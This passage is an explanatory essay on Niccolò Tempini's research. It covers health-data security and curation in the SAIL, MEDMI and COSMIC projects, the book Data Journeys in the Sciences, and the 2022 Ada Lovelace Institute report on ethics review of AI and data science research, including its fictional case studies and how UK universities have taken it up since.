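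The claim about better questions is harder to assess. Tempini and Leonelli concede that the analysts' knowledge would be useful even in a databank with no patients to protect, so some of the benefit they describe may come from employing good analysts. They also define "information security" to include keeping data reliable as evidence, which is bound to help research. The more interesting claim is that locks, masks and panels help too, but some of their examples don't bear on it. MEDMI's switch to flexible linking, for instance, was due at least as much to the problem of the flood as to patient confidentiality.

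Their reading of the obesity study is fair on its own, since the researchers had a safe alternative that would probably have worked. But if they count successes as evidence for security and blame failures on planning, no case could count against their argument.

Two British projects are also a narrow basis for general conclusions. Wales has a national health service that gives every patient a number, and a public body that could act as the go-between. A country where competing hospitals and insurers hold the records might find it much harder to copy SAIL. Tempini and Leonelli interviewed people who worked for the projects or used them, so the interviews provide little information about researchers who gave up or never applied. They were also close to one of their cases, MEDMI. In 2017 they and 11 others published an encyclopedia article on big data in environment and health, led by Lora Fleming,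 one of MEDMI's developers. This probably gave them better access, but it may also have made them more sympathetic to the MEDMI team's account of the project's troubles.

### Trusting the curators of cancer data

Confidentiality is hardly an issue in a later joint paper, *Actionable data for precision oncology* (Tempini and Leonelli, 2021). It examines COSMIC, a database of genetic mutations in cancer, run by the Sanger Institute near Cambridge. Users can download the data and analyse them wherever they like. The study draws on 21 interviews with staff and users, nearly all from two field visits totalling six days.

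COSMIC's curators read published papers on the genes they specialise in and enter the findings by hand. By 2015 they had rejected over 30% of the papers they examined for poor quality. Other staff import large genomic datasets by computer, with less checking. Drug developers use the database to decide which patients to recruit for a trial, and companies developing blood tests for cancer use it to see whether anyone else has found a particular mutation.

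Tempini and Leonelli wanted to know why people depend on COSMIC, a database they know contains errors. They borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who argues that we can trust people, who might betray us, but can only rely on objects. COSMIC's users trusted the curators to follow their published procedures, and a mistake in the data did not shake that trust. They decided case by case whether to rely on a particular entry.

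This kind of trust can make users less cautious. Some treated COSMIC as a complete record of everything scientists had seen, but its counts depend on which genes scientists like to study and which papers the curators had time to read. One developer of diagnostic tests complained of a bias towards mutations that laboratories often test for.

This comparison makes the argument about SAIL somewhat more convincing. Both databases have expert staff, but most of COSMIC's users never talk to them and often know little about how they choose what to include. SAIL's security rules may not create its analysts' knowledge, but they do require every researcher to consult the analysts before getting access.

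### *Data Journeys in the Sciences*

The edited book, which Springer published open access in 2020, applies the idea of a data journey beyond medicine. Historians, philosophers and sociologists write about ocean samples, particle physics, astronomy, climate records, archaeology and the authentication of paintings. Leonelli and Tempini ask what people have to do to data before anyone can use them as evidence, and how that work affects the conclusions. They wanted to challenge the view that data are ready-made evidence and that the only difficulty is interpreting them correctly.

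Leonelli first imagined the book as a straightforward comparison between disciplines. She gave that up after five years of discussion with Tempini and the contributors, because data kept crossing from one discipline to another and distant fields handled them in similar ways. The book instead follows the stages of a data journey. Its five main parts cover where data come from, how people group and display them, how they share them, how they interpret them, and what they use them for. According to the preface, real journeys are full of detours, so the order is mostly a convenience for readers.

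Tempini wrote a chapter with David Teira on the evidence that drug regulators accept, and a short closing piece on the artist Howardena Pindell's *Video Drawings*. His main chapter returns to MEDMI to look at what happens to data inside the computer. Some early calculations took months, so MEDMI's developers had to break up its weather and environmental datasets, which contained more than 9.5 billion values, and regroup the pieces.

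Researchers then changed the data further. Someone studying nettle pollen and humidity, for example, would select a month of pollen counts, average the humidity readings from within 100 km of the pollen station, and export the result as a new table. Tempini calls such a table a "data mix". Its humidity figures may not match any actual instrument reading, and Tempini argues that the mix is best regarded as a new object. This is slightly at odds with the book's title, since we normally expect a thing to stay the same thing over a journey.

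## The 2022 report on ethics review of AI and data science research

SAIL's review panel considers whether a study would benefit the public as well as whether its results might identify a patient. Much AI research never goes before such a panel. In *Looking before we leap*, Petermann, Tempini and colleagues (2022) examined whether existing ethics committees at universities and companies could review AI and data science research in this way.

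The Ada Lovelace Institute published the report on 13 December 2022, in partnership with Exeter's IDSAI and the Alan Turing Institute. Tempini's co-authors were Mylene Petermann and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Kirstie Whitaker of the Turing, and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia of the consultancy Kairoi. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) supported the work with a £100,000 grant.

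### How a research ethics committee works

A research ethics committee reviews a study before it starts. The researchers fill in a form about what they plan to do, how they will get consent and how they will protect the data. Many committees then use a checklist to sort the applications. A study that involves children or deceives its participants goes to the full committee, while one or two members may approve a low-risk study. The committee can approve a study, ask for changes or refuse it. It usually doesn't review a study again after approving it.

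The principles behind these reviews come from medicine. Judges at Nuremberg wrote the first well-known code in 1947 after hearing evidence about Nazi experiments on prisoners. The Belmont Report of 1979 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers deceived Black men with syphilis and left them untreated. Both documents assume that a researcher deals directly with a participant, who can ask questions and say no.

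Many ethics committees exempt research on public or existing data. A researcher who trains a model on 70,000 faces from a photo-sharing site never meets the people in the photos, and may not need a review. Petermann and colleagues cite a study that used facial recognition to guess people's sexual orientation. It passed ethics review because the researchers had taken the images from the internet, so it did not count as research on human subjects. Even a full review would normally have covered only the treatment of participants, not how a government might use the software.

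### Evidence from committees and companies

The five authors reviewed the literature, held workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private AI research institutions, and interviewed eight experts. Barbara Prainsack, who had helped Tempini during the doctorate, took part. The work covers only Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. It is good evidence of what worries people who know these committees well, but it can't show how many committees have each problem.

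University committees mostly rely on unpaid volunteers, and several participants called the work "thankless". Few committees have members who understand both the technical methods and the field where researchers want to use them. Their decisions also vary. Petermann and colleagues cite a 2011 survey of studies on American review boards, in which similar projects had received anything from unconditional approval to outright rejection.

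There are plenty of published AI principles, but most are about building and using AI products, so many committees fall back on data protection law. This gives them clear questions about storage and privacy, but it can keep them from asking whether a project is a good idea. The online workers who label training data are often badly paid, and some participants did not know whether their committees counted them as human subjects.

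Company committees were ahead of university committees in some ways. Participants from companies described full-time staff and reviews that considered effects on society. One company reviewed projects at several stages, including after publication, and another gave its researchers a list of datasets they must not use.

But they were much less open. None of the company committees in the study had outside members, and companies often asked the experts they consulted to sign non-disclosure agreements. Petermann and colleagues found no corporate lab that had published its criteria for ethics review. They also point to Google's "sensitive topics" review, which began in 2020. In at least three reported cases, Google told researchers to make a paper more positive or remove references to its products. Such a review may protect the company more than the public. The more favourable accounts of company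 practice come largely from the companies' own staff, and the authors acknowledge that they could not easily verify these accounts.

### What the authors recommend

The report has eight recommendations:

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| University and company ethics committees | Require researchers to state the likely effects of their work on society |
| University and company ethics committees | Review high-risk projects at several stages |
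| University and company ethics committees | Recruit members from more disciplines, and people whom the research may affect |
| Universities and companies | Set up shared training and collections of past cases |
| Company labs | Publish their review criteria and consult outsiders |
| UK policymakers, working with international bodies | Develop common principles for AI research, a "Belmont 2.0" |
| Funders, conference organisers and journal editors | Reward researchers who consider the effects of their work |
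| UK policymakers | Set aside money for ethics review |

Reviewing projects in stages would be the biggest change for most universities. Researchers would assess a project's possible effects while designing it, and the committee would review it before the main work began. The researchers would reassess those effects before publication, once they knew their findings. Two or three years later, the committee might check how other people had used the research.

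The main model for the first recommendation is a scheme at Stanford University. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) explains that the scheme's founders wanted it to cover harms to society, which American review boards are not designed to assess. Researchers applying for money from Stanford's AI institute must describe the harm their project might do and how they would reduce it. They receive the money only after working through any concerns with a panel of academics from several disciplines.

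In a pilot with 41 submissions, 58% of submitters said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. This is encouraging because researchers often resent ethics review. But the submitters were judging a scheme that controlled their funding, and their opinions don't show that the projects did less harm.

### Six invented proposals

Participants also complained about a lack of training material, so the authors wrote six fictional applications to an ethics committee. The Ada Lovelace Institute published them as a separate document, with questions for discussion and no model answers.

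One fictional team wants to study how people spread the false belief that sodium chlorite, an industrial chemical, cures diseases. It plans to separate users' identities from their posts, a method it borrows from SAIL. Another team is running a one-week event to generate artificial data about iodide in seawater. The other proposals are for a robotic hand that responds to human muscle signals, a game that reads autistic players' emotions from their faces, an app that records what social media platforms show people, and software that links tattoos to London gangs.

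The tattoo proposal shows most clearly what a conventional review can miss. The researchers want to train an image classifier on a database of more than 1.3 million photographs that police and prison officers have taken since 2009. An officer has labelled each tattoo with one of more than 83 gangs or with "none". The software would predict from a new photograph which gang, if any, the person belongs to. Police could use it to investigate suspects, and prisons to keep rivals apart. Officers now search the database by hand, which can take 14 hours for one suspect.

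A conventional committee would ask about consent, privacy and security. The applicants reply that the police collected the images lawfully, the files contain no names, and all photographs of facial tattoos have been removed. They will do the work on police laptops at a police site. A careful reviewer would still object that a distinctive tattoo can identify someone, and that people photographed during surveillance never consented. But a committee that exempts existing or anonymised data might let the project proceed.

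The more serious problems would remain even if the data were anonymous. The gang labels record what officers believed. If officers were quicker to suspect young Black men, the software would reproduce that bias, and its predictions would look more objective than an officer's hunch. The applicants plan to test the software against the "actual affiliation" of new prisoners, but they don't explain how anyone would determine that affiliation without asking officers again.

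Most of the people at risk are not in the database. Suppose police use the software on 1,000 people with tattoos, of whom 50 belong to a gang, and it correctly classifies 90% of members and 90% of non-members. It will flag 45 members and 95 non-members, so about two-thirds of the people it flags will not be in a gang. An innocent person with a barbed-wire tattoo could face a longer investigation or a harsher sentence. The applicants promise to attach a warning that the predictions are not 100% accurate, but a busy officer would not learn from it that most of the people flagged are not in a gang.

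The applicants admit some of these weaknesses, but only because the form has a section on wider harms. A committee could go further and ask who would be able to challenge a prediction, and whether the police might later use the software for something else. The applicants already mention that future research could predict a person's role in a gang.

### Objections to wider review

Participants disagreed most about whether a committee should be able to reject a project because of its possible effects on society. Some thought that research institutions should not decide this, and that researchers would come to see committees as policing harms that had not happened. They preferred to require a statement without judging its content. Others thought the statements would reveal a few projects that were plainly too dangerous, and that committees should be able to stop them. Petermann and colleagues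 leave the question open. This is a large gap, because a committee without the power to reject projects could only have advised the tattoo team.

Wider review would also be slower. Researchers already complain about delays, and some have abandoned projects because of them. The authors accept that reviewing projects in stages could multiply committee members' hours, so they would limit staged review to high-risk projects and pay the members. But committees sort projects largely by what applicants tell them, and the tattoo team describes its data as "non-personal". Application forms would need to ask how people might use the results, or projects like the tattoo project could still count as low-risk.

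Committees may also lack the knowledge to predict harm. The authors recommend training members, recruiting from more fields and consulting outsiders, including people the research might affect. They accept that even a well-chosen committee will fail to imagine some risks, which is a good reason to review a project again later.

The report's recommendations for companies are weaker. It calls for corporate labs to publish how many studies they approve, amend and reject, and suggests that labs worried about trade secrets could discuss their work with outsiders in general terms. It praises DeepMind, Google's AI lab, for consulting more than 30 outside experts about its protein-folding research. All of these measures are voluntary, and outsiders have little power to enforce them. A funder can withhold money from a university team, but not from a company that pays for its own research, and a company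 can avoid a conference's demand for an ethics statement by not publishing.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement on its effects on society. Some researchers called this a box-ticking exercise, and others found it hard to say anything useful about theoretical work. The following year the organisers replaced the separate statement with items on a checklist, which they still used in 2022.

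### Take-up since 2022

Universities have taken up these ideas slowly. The clearest sign of the report's influence comes from Oxford, where the central ethics committee read it during a review of its procedures that began in 2023. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop the committee helped organise in March 2024. Participants generally agreed that the existing principles and committees were a good basis for reviewing AI research. They suggested faster reviews, a panel of specialist advisers and periodic checks on projects that change. Some warned against treating a study as high-risk just because it uses AI.

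Gold and Purves (2026), in *Pushing the Limits*, found research ethics policies for 22 of the 24 universities in the Russell Group, a group of large British research universities. Most still followed the older model, defining ethical risk in terms of human participants and their data. Thirteen mentioned the environment, one of the wider effects that Petermann and colleagues wanted committees to consider, but reviewers had little or no guidance on how to weigh it.

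Uttley (2026), in *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use*, found that only 12 of 44 British universities had published AI guidance specifically for research. That guidance is mainly about using AI tools responsibly, so even those 12 may not have changed how their committees work. Some universities may have unpublished internal rules.

Tempini's university seems to have kept the usual test, at least for researchers who use AI as a tool. According to the University of Exeter's *Responsible use of AI in research* page in January 2026, these researchers might need an ethics review if their use of AI involved human participants' data. They were left to consider the environmental impact themselves.

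Lukaševičienė, Aliukonis and colleagues (2026), working elsewhere in Europe, compare traditional one-time ethics review with several other models, including monitoring after approval and self-assessment by researchers.

The AHRC built the report's recommendations into its Responsible AI programme, according to *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*, a page from UKRI, the umbrella body for Britain's research councils. UKRI wrote the page before the report was published, so it is evidence of the AHRC's plans, not of what applicants have to do now.

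### Tempini's public statements on AI

Tempini has said little in public about AI outside academic publications. *Ethics committees ‘struggling to deal with’ AI research* (Times Higher Education, 2022), published on the same day as the report, quoted Tempini as saying that the report would offer "direct, practice-oriented guidance" on governing research ethics. Tempini hoped it would help local decision-makers find an approach that was ethically sound and practical for their organisations to maintain.

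On 26 April 2023, Tempini also presented the report in a seminar for Digit (2023), a British research centre on digital technology and work. The seminar was part of a series on responsible innovation, and Digit put a recording online. Tempini does not appear to have commented publicly on AI alignment or catastrophic risk from AI.
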